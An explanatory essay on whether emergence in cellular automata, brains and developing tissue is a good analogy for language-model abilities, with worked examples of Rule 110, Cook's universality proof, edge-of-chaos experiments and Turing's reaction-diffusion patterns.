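# Emergence in complex systems as an analogy for the abilities of language models

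## The argument from simple rules and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, at each step calculating how likely each possible piece is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Some critics argue that a system that only predicts the next word cannot understand or reason. A common reply is an argument by analogy, which compares language models to other systems where simple steps produce impressive results. In an ant colony, each ant reacts to what is near it. In a brain, cells pass signals to other cells. In the Game of Life, a mathematical toy, squares on a grid switch on and off according to their neighbours, producing patterns far richer than anyone would expect from the rules. Scientists call this emergence, which roughly means that a whole behaves in ways that are hard to foresee from its parts.

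People phrase this dismissal in many ways. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in 2025 that the models make "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper quotes and criticizes that line in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. In an early 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson collected "justa next-token predictor", "justa gigantic autocomplete" and "justa stochastic parrot", and named the habit Justaism. A stochastic parrot, a phrase from 2021, is a system that strings words together by probability without grasping their meaning. Aaronson objects mainly to the conclusion speakers then draw, that powerful AI must be a fantasy. *Against LLM Reductionism* lists other beliefs that such phrases encourage, including that nothing sophisticated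 happens inside a language model and that it works purely by rote memory.

On the other side, the novelist Robin Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, accepts that the models emit one token after another but rejects the word "just", because nuclear fission, too, is only uranium atoms releasing neutrons. The dispute continues. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread, Aaronson (2026) titled a blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, then had to add a note explaining the irony because so many readers missed it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the result was confirmed within a day by the organisations behind Lean, the language in which a computer checked the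 proof, and behind Lean's mathematical library. The proof shows that these models can do very hard mathematics, but not where the ability came from or whether larger models will gain others. Writers also use the analogy with emergence to address those questions.

### Cellular automata and neural networks

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each with a few possible states, that all update together by the same local rule. A local rule determines the next state of one part of a system from the states of its near neighbours, with no action at a distance (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Cellular Automata*, 2012). For example, in a single row of black and white cells, the rule might be that a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. One black cell in a white row then becomes two black cells with a white one between them, and the next steps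 can be worked out by hand on squared paper. The rules of two famous automata, the Game of Life and Rule 110, are not much longer.

An artificial neural network also consists of many copies of a simple part, called a unit. The course notes *Neural networks (beginning with the perceptron)* (2026) give a unit's whole calculation in one line:

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad \hat{y} = f(z)$$

The unit multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a fixed offset $b$ (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function $f$. One popular choice of $f$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a bias of 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the unit outputs 0. If the first input is 6 instead, the sum is 1 and the unit outputs 1.

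Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The function $f$ is simple, but without it each unit would only take a weighted sum, and a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

The word "neural" comes from a simplified model of the human neuron from 1943. In the textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2020) note that the modern use of networks for language no longer draws on that biology. The name is therefore not evidence of how closely a network resembles a brain, which has to be investigated separately.

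A language model's inputs represent text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Most current models arrange their units in a design called the transformer, which adds steps that let the calculation at each token use the tokens before it. Each pass through the network produces a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. Sloan puts the length of this list at about 250,000 for Google's Gemini. The software picks a token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the chatbot's answer is complete.

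### How developers train a language model

The network's weights start out random, so its output is noise. It then trains on existing text through a task called next-token prediction. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares them with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. For example, if the text is "apples grow on trees" and the network gave "trees" a probability of 0.1, the error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. With a probability of 0.5, the error would be about 0.7. The average error is called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

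A procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight in the network, how the error $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over an enormous quantity of text. Trained models learn that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" needs an object, though no one enters either fact by hand. Both examples come from an explainer on emergence by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

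After this first stage, the model continues text but is not yet a chatbot. Piper installed GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in this raw state and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented detail about a president resigning under fire, because in ordinary text an answer seldom follows a fragment like that. To get answers, developers train the model further to follow instructions, then use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that score well on criteria such as accuracy or user satisfaction.

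Piper concludes from this that today's chatbots are not simply next-token predictors. A reader replied under the article that all of them are, at every stage, since later training only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right about the form of the output, because the models still produce probabilities for one token at a time. But Piper is right that the aim of training has changed, because reinforcement learning adjusts the weights according to how good a response is rather than which token came next in a document.

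They also disagree about which stage of training matters more, which is harder to settle. Piper credits almost all of the intelligent behaviour to later training, while the reader says that almost all of the information is already in the raw model. Aaronson's impression in 2024 supports the reader: even before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 seemed cleverer than GPT-3, and GPT-3 cleverer than GPT-2, and the biggest differences among them were in the amounts of computation and data. Since then developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, especially in the "reasoning models" that Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) survey in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, so later training may well contribute more now than it did then.

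### Three things that people call the simple rule

When someone says that a language model follows a simple rule, they could mean the arithmetic of a single unit, the next-token objective, or the training procedure that adjusts the weights. People probably mix these up because all three can be stated briefly.

The arithmetic each unit performs is the closest thing in a network to the local rule of a cellular automaton, and it runs every time anyone uses the model. Every unit uses the same formula, but the weights differ, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. Describing only the formula leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes a trained network from one with random weights.

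The next-token objective defines success in the first stage of training but leaves open how the network achieves it. The blogger Mills illustrates this with a prompt about two kinds of pet on Mars, squoobledoops with two legs and bonglebloops with three. The prompt ends by saying that my pet has two legs, so it is most likely a … The text predictor on an Android phone offers "lot", "bit" and "little", while a language model offers "squoobledoop". Both systems predict the next word, but the language model does it far better, so we can tell little from the name of the task about how well a system performs it. Mills also takes the answer as proof that the model has built an internal representation of the pets and their legs, but one right answer cannot prove that.

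Scott Alexander makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person working on a sum is not thinking about either. Alexander's best evidence comes from a task that is literally next-token prediction, predicting where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude does this and found a method that nobody could have inferred from the objective. Claude represents quantities such as the position in the line along curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves.

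Finally, the training procedure is backpropagation together with gradient descent. It changes the weights and runs only while developers are training the model. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed and only the arithmetic runs.

Arguments can start with one of these and end with another. Mills grants that language models predict the next token, then replies that to call them "just" that is like calling Beethoven's symphonies "just pressure fluctuations". Pressure fluctuations are what a symphony physically consists of when an orchestra plays it. Next-token prediction is not what a language model consists of; it is the job that developers trained it to do. The proper counterpart of the moving air is the arithmetic in the units. So the critic has made a claim about the task, and the reply deals with a claim about the material. (Stephen Turner makes the same switch in *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching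 Sand to Think* (2026), pairing next-token prediction with the signals that cross synapses.)

This matters because a critic can accept the whole Beethoven comparison and still hold the objection. The critic can agree that weighted sums may add up to anything, but argue that practice at predicting text teaches a network only the surface of language. Answering that argument requires evidence about what a network has to learn to predict text well, which the comparison with symphonies and synapses does not provide.

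### Three uses of the analogy

Writers use the comparison with ant colonies, brains and automata in three different ways, often within a page of one another. These are easier to examine as numbered steps.

As a rebuttal, the analogy attacks an inference:

1. Critics argue that a language model follows a simple rule, and that its behaviour must therefore be simple or shallow.
2. Some systems that follow simple rules, such as the Game of Life, behave in very complicated ways.
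3. So a simple rule does not prove simple behaviour.
4. So "it only predicts the next token" does not, by itself, prove that a language model cannot reason or understand.

The conclusion is negative. Someone can accept all four steps and still believe, on other grounds, that language models understand nothing.

As an explanation, the analogy offers an account of where abilities come from:

1. In an ant colony or a brain, the abilities of the whole come from the interaction of many simple parts, none of which has those abilities.
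2. A neural network consists of many simple units that interact.
3. Nobody wrote the network's abilities into it.
4. So the abilities of a language model, too, come from the interaction of its many units.

This idea is much older than language models. Jurafsky and Martin open their chapter with Alan Turing's 1948 remark that machines of a certain kind can "behave in a very complicated manner when the number of units is large". Berti and colleagues trace the modern version to the physicist John Hopfield. In 1982 Hopfield considered physical systems in which many simple elements produce order, such as the stable magnetic orientations of a solid or the vortices in a fluid, and asked whether useful computation could arise in the same way from many simple neurons. His example was memory, in which a network could settle into a stored pattern when given only part of it. Recent papers largely assume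 this framing. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) opens by calling language models complex systems that come to write grammatical sentences and make predictions in line with real-world knowledge, though they are trained only to predict the next word.

CSET states the explanation in its broadest form. Engineers design a car part by part, and a mechanic can swap a broken part for an identical one, but CSET suggests that a bureaucracy can't be repaired this way. Most software resembles the car. Deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks, is different because programmers specify how the network learns, not how it should produce any particular result. CSET describes what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed". It concludes that every ability and internal property of a trained network is emergent,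 and that only the network's very simple structure and its training algorithm are designed.

CSET's claim is about how abilities get into a network, so it covers abilities that improve slowly and predictably as well as those that appear suddenly. It understates how much developers choose. They pick the training text, and in the later stages they train for particular behaviour, such as following instructions. But CSET is right that developers do not write the weights that produce the behaviour.

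Using the analogy to forecast the abilities of future models requires two more terms, scale and capability. Scale means the size of a model, the amount of its training data, or the amount of computation used to train it, and these can grow separately. A capability is a kind of task that a model performs reliably, as measured by its behavior.

1. In some physical systems a steady change in one quantity brings a sudden change in kind, as when cooling water freezes.
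2. As developers increased the scale of language models, larger models showed capabilities that smaller ones lacked, and the results of the smaller ones had given no warning.
3. Developers will go on increasing scale.
4. So larger models will gain further capabilities, some of them suddenly and without warning.

Berti and colleagues compare the emergence of these abilities to freezing and other phase transitions because performance on a task stays close to chance until scale passes a threshold, then jumps. CSET gives three-digit addition as the standard example and explains why such jumps worry people who work on policy. If a model suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities at a certain scale, its developers would have less time to prepare than if the ability had developed gradually.

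A forecast can also predict new abilities without predicting that they will appear suddenly. In 2024 Aaronson said that GPT-2 struggled with grade-school mathematics, GPT-3.5 could do most of it, and GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate courses in mathematics and science, while the International Mathematical Olympiad was still too hard. Aaronson then asked how far the sequence would go. A forecaster who extended it would have expected models to do harder and harder mathematics, without having to assume a threshold at any point.

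## What cellular automata show

The clearest evidence that a simple rule can produce complicated behaviour comes from cellular automata, because anyone can write down the whole rule and check each step. The best known is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Horton Conway made public in 1970. It runs on an endless grid of squares, each either live or dead. A square has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all squares update together:

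- A live square stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead square becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it stays dead.

In a horizontal row of three live squares, the two at the ends have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle one has two and stays live. The squares directly above and below the middle have three, so they become live, and the row is now vertical. One step later it is horizontal again.

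In Conway's Game of Life, five live squares in the right arrangement make a glider, which returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Conway guessed that no finite pattern could grow forever, partly to provoke someone into finding a pattern that did. Bill Gosper found one, the glider gun, which releases new gliders as it repeats its cycle.

A regular stream of gliders from a gun can carry a signal, with a glider standing for 1 and a gap for 0. Some collisions destroy both gliders, so if a second gun fires across the path of the stream, its gliders get through only where the stream has a gap. This turns every 1 in the input into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, which makes the arrangement a NOT gate. Other arrangements give the remaining gates a computer needs, and combining them with timing devices and memory makes a programmable computer. The Game of Life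 is therefore Turing-complete, or universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right starting pattern and enough room and time. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram dates the first outline of a proof to the 1970s.

### Rule 110 by hand

An elementary cellular automaton is a single row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in 2³ = 8 ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Many of them are equivalent if left and right, black and white, or both are swapped, which leaves 88 distinct rules, as *Classification of Cellular Automata based on the Hamming distance* (2024) explains.

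In the table for Rule 110, the top line gives the colours of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. The bottom line gives the cell's new colour.

| Now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line also gives the rule its name, since 01101110 in binary is 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110.

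The first row is white except for one black cell. The cell to its left has the pattern 001, which gives 1, so it turns black. The black cell has 010 and stays black, and the cell to its right has 100 and stays white. The second row therefore has two black cells, and by the same reasoning the third has three. The middle cell of those three has the pattern 111, which gives 0, so the fourth row is 1101. The white cell between the black ones has 101 and turns black, so the fifth row has five black cells together.

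| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 1 |

In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Matthew Cook (2009) states the rule in one sentence: a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the row 11111, surrounded by white cells, becomes 110001.

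These rows show little of what appears later. Over hundreds of steps, most of the picture fills with a regular texture of small white triangles that repeats every seven steps. Diagonal stripes start near the left edge every 80 steps, while part of the right side looks random for a long time. Small structures travel across the texture like gliders in the Game of Life, and Cook suggested the name "LeftLife" for the rule, according to *Computation and Universality* (2013).

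### How many of the 256 rules are like this

In 1983 Wolfram looked at thousands of pictures of cellular automata that had started from random rows, and sorted them by eye into four classes. Automata in class 1, such as Rule 0, soon reach a uniform state. Those in class 2, such as Rule 4, settle into simple structures that stay fixed or repeat every few steps. Those in class 3, such as Rule 45, keep producing patterns that look mostly random. Those in class 4, such as Rule 110, mix order and randomness, with localised structures that move around and interact in complicated ways. These examples come from Wolfram's *Tables of Cellular Automaton Properties* (1986).

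The number of rich rules among the 256 depends on the starting row and on who is counting. Wolfram found that about 14% of the rules do more than repeat themselves when the row starts with a single black cell. Of these, 24 produce nested patterns, in which the same shape recurs at larger and larger sizes, and Wolfram counts ten that look random in the chapter *The World of Simple Programs*. For random starting rows, Wolfram's book gives Rule 110 and the three rules that result from exchanging its left and right or black and white as the only clear cases of class 4. *A Note on Elementary Cellular Automata Classification* (2013) also puts rules 41, 54 and 106 in class 4, which brings the class to 14 rules when all mirror images and colour swaps are included.

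| What counts as rich | Starting row | Rules out of 256 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than repetition (Wolfram) | one black cell | about 36 | 14% |
| Looks random (*The World of Simple Programs*) | one black cell | 10 | 4% |
| Class 3 or 4 (*A Note on Elementary Cellular Automata Classification*) | random | 40 | 16% |
| Class 4 (*A Note on Elementary Cellular Automata Classification*) | random | 14 | 5% |
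| Clear cases of class 4 (Wolfram) | random | 4 | 2% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, point out that Wolfram never defined class 4 more precisely than in a short description like the one above. This leads to conflicting classifications. For example, the 2013 note puts Rule 106 in class 4 and *Classification of Cellular Automata based on the Hamming distance* puts it in class 3, although both drew on Wolfram's own software, WolframAlpha. The 2024 paper adds that the rule behaves like class 1 if the ends of the row stay fixed. Rule 225, which is Rule 106 with left and right swapped and black and white swapped, appears in Wolfram's book among the nested patterns.

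Wolfram replies that such borderline cases are rare, and that most reasonable definitions agree on how to classify most automata. That seems fair for classes 1 and 2. But the classes only describe a rule's behaviour. *How local rules generate emergent structure in cellular automata* (2026) notes that they do not explain how the rule produces it.

The automata show that *some* simple rules produce rich behaviour. That is enough to rebut "just a next-token predictor", but it does not mean that simple rules usually do. On any of these counts, most of the 256 rules die out, freeze or repeat, so a system known only to run one of them will probably do something dull. These percentages do not carry over to other systems, though. Wolfram finds many more examples of class 4 when cells can have more than two colours or depend on cells further away. We have to study a particular system to learn whether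 its behaviour is rich.

### How Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal

In *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (1984), Wolfram suggested that class 4 automata were probably universal, and in 1985 he conjectured that Rule 110 was universal. Cook proved the conjecture while working as Wolfram's assistant. He had completed the basic construction by 1994, but his proof, *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, came out only in 2004, after Wolfram's book.

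The standard way to prove a system universal is to show that it can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table. Rule 110 has no head and no tape, so Cook got there in three translations:

1. Turn the Turing machine into a tag system. This is a string of symbols that shrinks at the front and grows at the end. Each step removes a fixed number of symbols from the front, and the first of them determines what to add at the end.
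2. Turn the tag system into a cyclic tag system, which uses only the symbols 0 and 1 and a fixed list of strings. Each step removes one symbol from the front. If it was a 1, the next string on the list goes on the end. If it was a 0, the machine skips that string. After the last string, the list starts again.
3. Turn the cyclic tag system into a starting row for Rule 110.

*Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) gives a small example of a cyclic tag system, with the list 101, 110, 10 and the starting string 11. The first symbol is 1, so we remove it and add 101 to the end, which gives 1101. The next is also 1, so we remove it and add 110, which gives 101110. The next is 1 again, so we remove it and add 10, which gives 0111010. The list now starts over at 101, but the first symbol is 0, so we remove it and add nothing, which leaves 111010. Surprisingly, a procedure this crude can run any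 program.

The third translation is the difficult one. Groups of gliders in the middle of the row represent the string. The list is an endlessly repeating pattern of gliders that moves left from the right side of the row. When the first of these gliders hit the first symbol of the string, the collision produces either a "rejector" or an "acceptor", depending on the symbol. A rejector destroys the next string from the list as it arrives. An acceptor turns that string into gliders that pass through the existing symbols and come out at the far end. There they collide with "ossifiers", groups of gliders that keep arriving from the left, and become stationary symbols at the end of the string.

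All of this depends on spacing. Two gliders may pass through each other or turn into something else, depending on the remainder when the distance between them is divided by 4 or by 6. To keep the remainders right, the length of nearly every string on the list must be a multiple of 6. Cook's first design, in February 1994, did not work because an equation that the spacings had to satisfy was odd on one side and even on the other. Fixing it took some weeks. Richard (2008) later published a proof that avoids what Richard calls Cook's "long and complex combinatorial arguments".

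Rule 110 has the same eight entries whatever program it runs, so everything that distinguishes one program from another is in the starting row: the instructions on the right, the data in the middle and the timing on the left. A single ossifier consists of four groups of gliders separated by exactly thirteen, eleven and twelve copies of a spacer block, and a formula gives the distance to the next ossifier. Cook also describes some tiny Turing machines that can run Rule 110 and so are universal themselves, but a program has to be made much larger to run on them. The translation also seemed to take exponential time, until Neary and Woods found in 2006 that the time need only grow polynomially.

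Cook's row also has to continue forever in both directions. No one knows whether Rule 110 is universal when it starts from a finite pattern, according to the *Rule 110* page on Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) similarly notes that, for Rule 124, the mirror image of Rule 110, Cook's construction does not settle the separate problem of growth from a single cell. So the theorem does not cover the pattern we worked out by hand.

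Arranging simple rules can even reproduce a more complex one. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (2026) reproduces Rule 110 with three other rules that alternate from cell to cell along the row. Each of the three is trivial on its own and treats left and right alike, so in this construction the left-right asymmetry of Rule 110 comes only from their order.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

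Wolfram drew a much larger conclusion from results like these, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. It holds that almost every process that does not look obviously simple is a computation, and that nearly all these computations are equally sophisticated. In Wolfram's words, there is "essentially just one highest level of computational sophistication", and most complicated-looking processes reach it. The weather and the human brain would both be examples.

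The Principle is a conjecture, and Wolfram acknowledges how far it goes beyond the theorem. A universal rule can perform a sophisticated computation if someone sets up the right starting state. Under the Principle, ordinary, simple starting states also lead to equally sophisticated computations whenever the result does not look simple. Wolfram's evidence is that complex behaviour appeared early in almost every kind of simple program in the book, and that more complicated rules seldom added much. Wolfram also calls the Principle partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, which makes it hard to say what observation would count against it. Wolfram uses the Principle to argue for computational irreducibility, the idea that for many processes there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to run them.

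Critics of *A New Kind of Science* accepted that Rule 110 is universal but thought that Wolfram overstated its importance. In 2003, the mathematician Lawrence Gray found the Principle of Computational Equivalence vague and hard to test, and objected that it conflated different kinds of universality. Computer scientists have spent decades sorting problems into finer levels of difficulty, and the Principle puts nearly everything on one level. The physicist Steven Weinberg complained that Wolfram's methods had not satisfactorily explained any real system. Steven Krantz, another mathematician, questioned whether an automaton that draws something like a leopard's spots tells us how the spots form on a leopard, or what they are for. Scott Aaronson argued that Wolfram's proposals about physics could not fit both special relativity and the results of Bell tests, which are experiments on pairs of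 widely separated particles.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil raised the objection that matters most for the analogy with AI. He said that Wolfram had overlooked the difference between hardware and software. Two computers can be equally powerful while running very unequal programs. For example, a laptop is universal whether it is displaying a screensaver or forecasting the weather.

### Being able to compute anything and doing something useful

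Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three senses in which an automaton can be said to compute. It may perform a useful task, with the starting row as the input and the final row as the output. It may be universal, given specially prepared starting states. Or it may store, transmit and combine information, which researchers measure without asking whether any of it is useful.

They think scientists pay too much attention to universality. A natural process is extremely unlikely to meet the engineered starting state that universal computation requires. An engineer who wants to recognise faces gains nothing from knowing that the Game of Life could in principle simulate a face recogniser, because the simulation would be far too inefficient to use. They note that the same argument had already come up about neural networks. Researchers had designed universal computers made of neural networks on paper,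 and some psychologists replied that this had little to do with how minds work. The psychologists were right about the logic, since we can't learn what a particular network does from a proof that networks of its kind can be universal.

A rule that produces complicated patterns does not necessarily perform a useful function. One simple-sounding task is to turn a circle of black and white cells all black if most cells start black, and all white if most start white. The obvious rule, which gives each cell the majority colour among itself and its two neighbours, fails because two adjacent cells of the same colour never change, and the circle usually freezes into stripes. No cell has access to the total, so information about the count has to travel around the whole circle.

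Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin devised a rule that does much better, though they were studying how to compute reliably with faulty parts and did not have this task in mind. Write $s_i$ for the colour of cell $i$, with 1 for black:

$$s_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \text{majority}(s_i,\ s_{i-1},\ s_{i-3}) & \text{if } s_i = 0\\ \text{majority}(s_i,\ s_{i+1},\ s_{i+3}) & \text{if } s_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

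Each white cell takes the majority colour among itself and two cells to its left, and each black cell does the same with two cells to its right. Where one colour clearly dominates, it takes over. Where the colours are evenly mixed, a checkerboard or a sharp boundary forms and spreads until a larger region determines the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues measured about 98% correct answers over a wide range of starting rows, but the rule got about a fifth of the rows wrong when the numbers of black and white cells were nearly equal. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* notes that no single two-colour rule solves the task perfectly, but two rules applied in turn can.

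### The dispute over the edge of chaos

Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, proposed looking for the most capable rules near a phase transition between order and chaos. Computation requires a system to store, transmit and modify information. Intuitively, a frozen automaton cannot transmit information and a chaotic one cannot keep it, so the most capable rules should lie in between.

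Langton used a number called λ (lambda) to locate this region. For two colours, λ is the share of entries in the rule's table that give black. Rule 110 has five out of eight, so its λ is 0.625. The Game of Life has 140 out of 512, or about 0.27. Langton sampled many automata and found that as λ rose from zero, rows typically froze at first, then repeated, then formed long-lived complex patterns, and finally became chaotic. These behaviours correspond to Wolfram's classes 1, 2, 4 and 3, in that order.

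Mitchell and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which Norman Packard tested whether evolution would lead automata to this in-between region. Packard used a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of rules on a task, discards the worst and replaces them with mutated mixtures of the rest. The task was to decide which colour was in the majority, and each cell's next colour depended on seven cells. The first generation had λ values spread evenly from 0 to 1. After 100 generations the rules had gathered around 0.24 and 0.83, close to where Packard had placed the two transitions to chaos, at roughly 0.25 and 0.80. There are two transitions because exchanging black and white turns a low λ into a high one. Packard concluded that when a task requires complex computation, evolution tends to select rules near the edge of chaos.

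Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield repeated the experiment and got a different result. They ran the algorithm 30 times, each time with 100 rules on circles of 149 cells, and tested every rule on 300 starting rows per generation. After 100 generations the rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none were in the regions where Packard had found them.

Mitchell and colleagues also explained why λ should be near one half for this task. The task treats black and white alike. A rule with a low λ turns most patterns white, so it will remove black cells from some rows with a black majority and may give the wrong answer. The rule of Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin has a λ of exactly one half, in the middle of the supposedly chaotic zone, but its behaviour is not chaotic. Values near one half are also likely by chance, because far more rules have a λ near one half than near 0 or 1. When Mitchell and colleagues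 turned selection off and let rules survive at random, the population still drifted towards one half within about ten generations.

The two peaks came from a shortcut. Most successful rules either turned the row white unless it contained a large enough block of black cells, which they made grow, or did the same with the colors swapped. A large black block is a fair sign of a black majority, and a λ a little below one half helps prevent such blocks from forming by accident. The best of these rules reached about 95%, compared with 98% for the hand-made rule, and did considerably worse on longer rows, where the hand-made rule still did well. So even 100 generations of direct selection for the task produced a rough method that depended on the length of the row.

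It is still unclear why Packard's result was different. Mitchell and colleagues could not get all the original settings, and adding a mechanism Packard had used to keep the population diverse made little difference. Packard had not reported how well the rules in each region performed, so the ones near the edge of chaos may not have been good at the task. The 1993 experiment removed the main evidence for the idea but did not refute it in general, because a task that favours λ near one half is a poor way to test it.

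λ is also a rough instrument. It describes averages over many rules, and individual rules with the same λ can behave very differently. Rule 122 has five black entries, like Rule 110, and the 2013 note puts it in class 3. Langton did not intend λ to work for families of rules as small as the elementary ones. Wolfram, too, doubts that class 4 is essentially a boundary, and writes in *Four Classes of Behavior* that some of its features, such as localised structures, seem to have no direct connection with lying between classes 2 and 3.

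Automata that look chaotic can have hidden structure. James Hanson and Crutchfield developed filters that remove the random-looking background from a picture of an automaton, and these sometimes revealed moving particles like those in class 4. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that an automaton that looks completely random could conceivably be running a universal computer.

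## How local rules build bodies and brains

Conway and Wolfram could study any rule they liked, but an embryo's rules have to produce a working animal nearly every time. Almost all its cells carry the same genes, and each responds mainly to the chemicals around it, yet fingers and brain tissue form in the right places. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952), Alan Turing proposed an explanation for part of this. Two chemicals that react with each other and spread through a uniform tissue can settle into spots or stripes.

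### How a uniform tissue gets a pattern

An early embryo is close to a perfect sphere. It would stay uniform if the same reactions ran in every cell and diffusion evened out any differences. Turing proposed that it can develop into a non-spherical animal, such as a horse, because no embryo is exactly uniform. Molecules react at random moments, so one cell always has slightly more of a chemical than the next, and under some conditions that difference grows.

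Turing demonstrated this with two neighbouring cells and two imaginary chemicals, X and Y. Reactions produce X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, so X speeds up the production of both and Y slows it down. Everything balances when both concentrations are 1. Y also leaks between the cells nine times as readily as X. Suppose that by chance the first cell has 1.06 of X and 1.02 of Y, while the second has 0.94 and 0.98. This is what happens in the first cell:

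| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Excess over equilibrium | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rate at which reactions add more | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Rate at which it leaks to the second cell | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Net rate of increase | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Each excess grows at a rate of twice its own size, so the growth is exponential, and the second cell falls below equilibrium just as fast. In a sealed cell, the extra Y would build up and bring X back down to 1. Here most of the new Y flows into the second cell and suppresses X there instead.

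### A worked example

Biologists call a chemical like X an activator and one like Y an inhibitor. In a continuous tissue, let $u$ and $v$ be the small amounts by which the activator and the inhibitor differ from equilibrium:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = a u + b v + D_u \nabla^2 u, \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = c u + d v + D_v \nabla^2 v$$

The numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ describe the reactions near equilibrium, and $D_u$ and $D_v$ describe how fast each chemical spreads. $\nabla^2$ measures how far the concentration at a point is below the average immediately around it. The equations are therefore a local rule, but they apply to smoothly varying quantities instead of black and white cells.

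Krause, Gaffney and colleagues (2021), in *Modern Perspectives on Near-Equilibrium Analysis of Turing Systems*, review Turing's method, which is still the standard one. It treats any small disturbance as a sum of waves and asks which of them grow. Diffusion flattens a wave of length $\ell$ at the rate $Dq$, where $q = (2\pi/\ell)^2$, so short waves fade faster than long ones. A pattern can start under two conditions:

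- Without diffusion, the equilibrium is stable: $a + d < 0$ and $ad - bc > 0$.
- With diffusion, some wave grows: $D_v a + D_u d > 2\sqrt{D_u D_v (ad - bc)}$.

Together these require the inhibitor to spread faster than the activator. For example, let $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 3$ and $d = -2$, with $D_u = 1$ and $D_v = r$. Then $a + d = -1$ and $ad - bc = 1$, so a well-stirred mixture returns to equilibrium. Once the chemicals can diffuse, a wave grows if this quantity is negative:

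$$(1 - q)(-2 - rq) + 3 = rq^2 - (r - 2)q + 1$$

If both chemicals spread equally fast, $r$ is 1 and the quantity is $q^2 + q + 1$, which is always positive, so every wave dies out. The quantity can go below zero only if $r > 2$ and $(r-2)^2 > 4r$, so $r$ must exceed $4 + 2\sqrt{3}$, or about 7.5. At $r = 10$, waves between about 7.8 and 16 units long grow. The fastest-growing wave is about 11 units long and doubles in height roughly every six units of time. Diffusion alone smooths out differences in concentration, and these reactions alone return to balance, but together they produce a pattern.

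Only a whole number of waves can fit on a ring of tissue. With $r = 10$, a ring less than 7.8 units around stays uniform, and one 22 units around usually develops two peaks. Turing thought this might explain the five to ten tentacles around the head of *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, and the rings of leaves on woodruff. It explained flowers less well. If petal numbers depended only on how many waves fit, five and seven should be about equally common across species, but five is very common and seven is rare.

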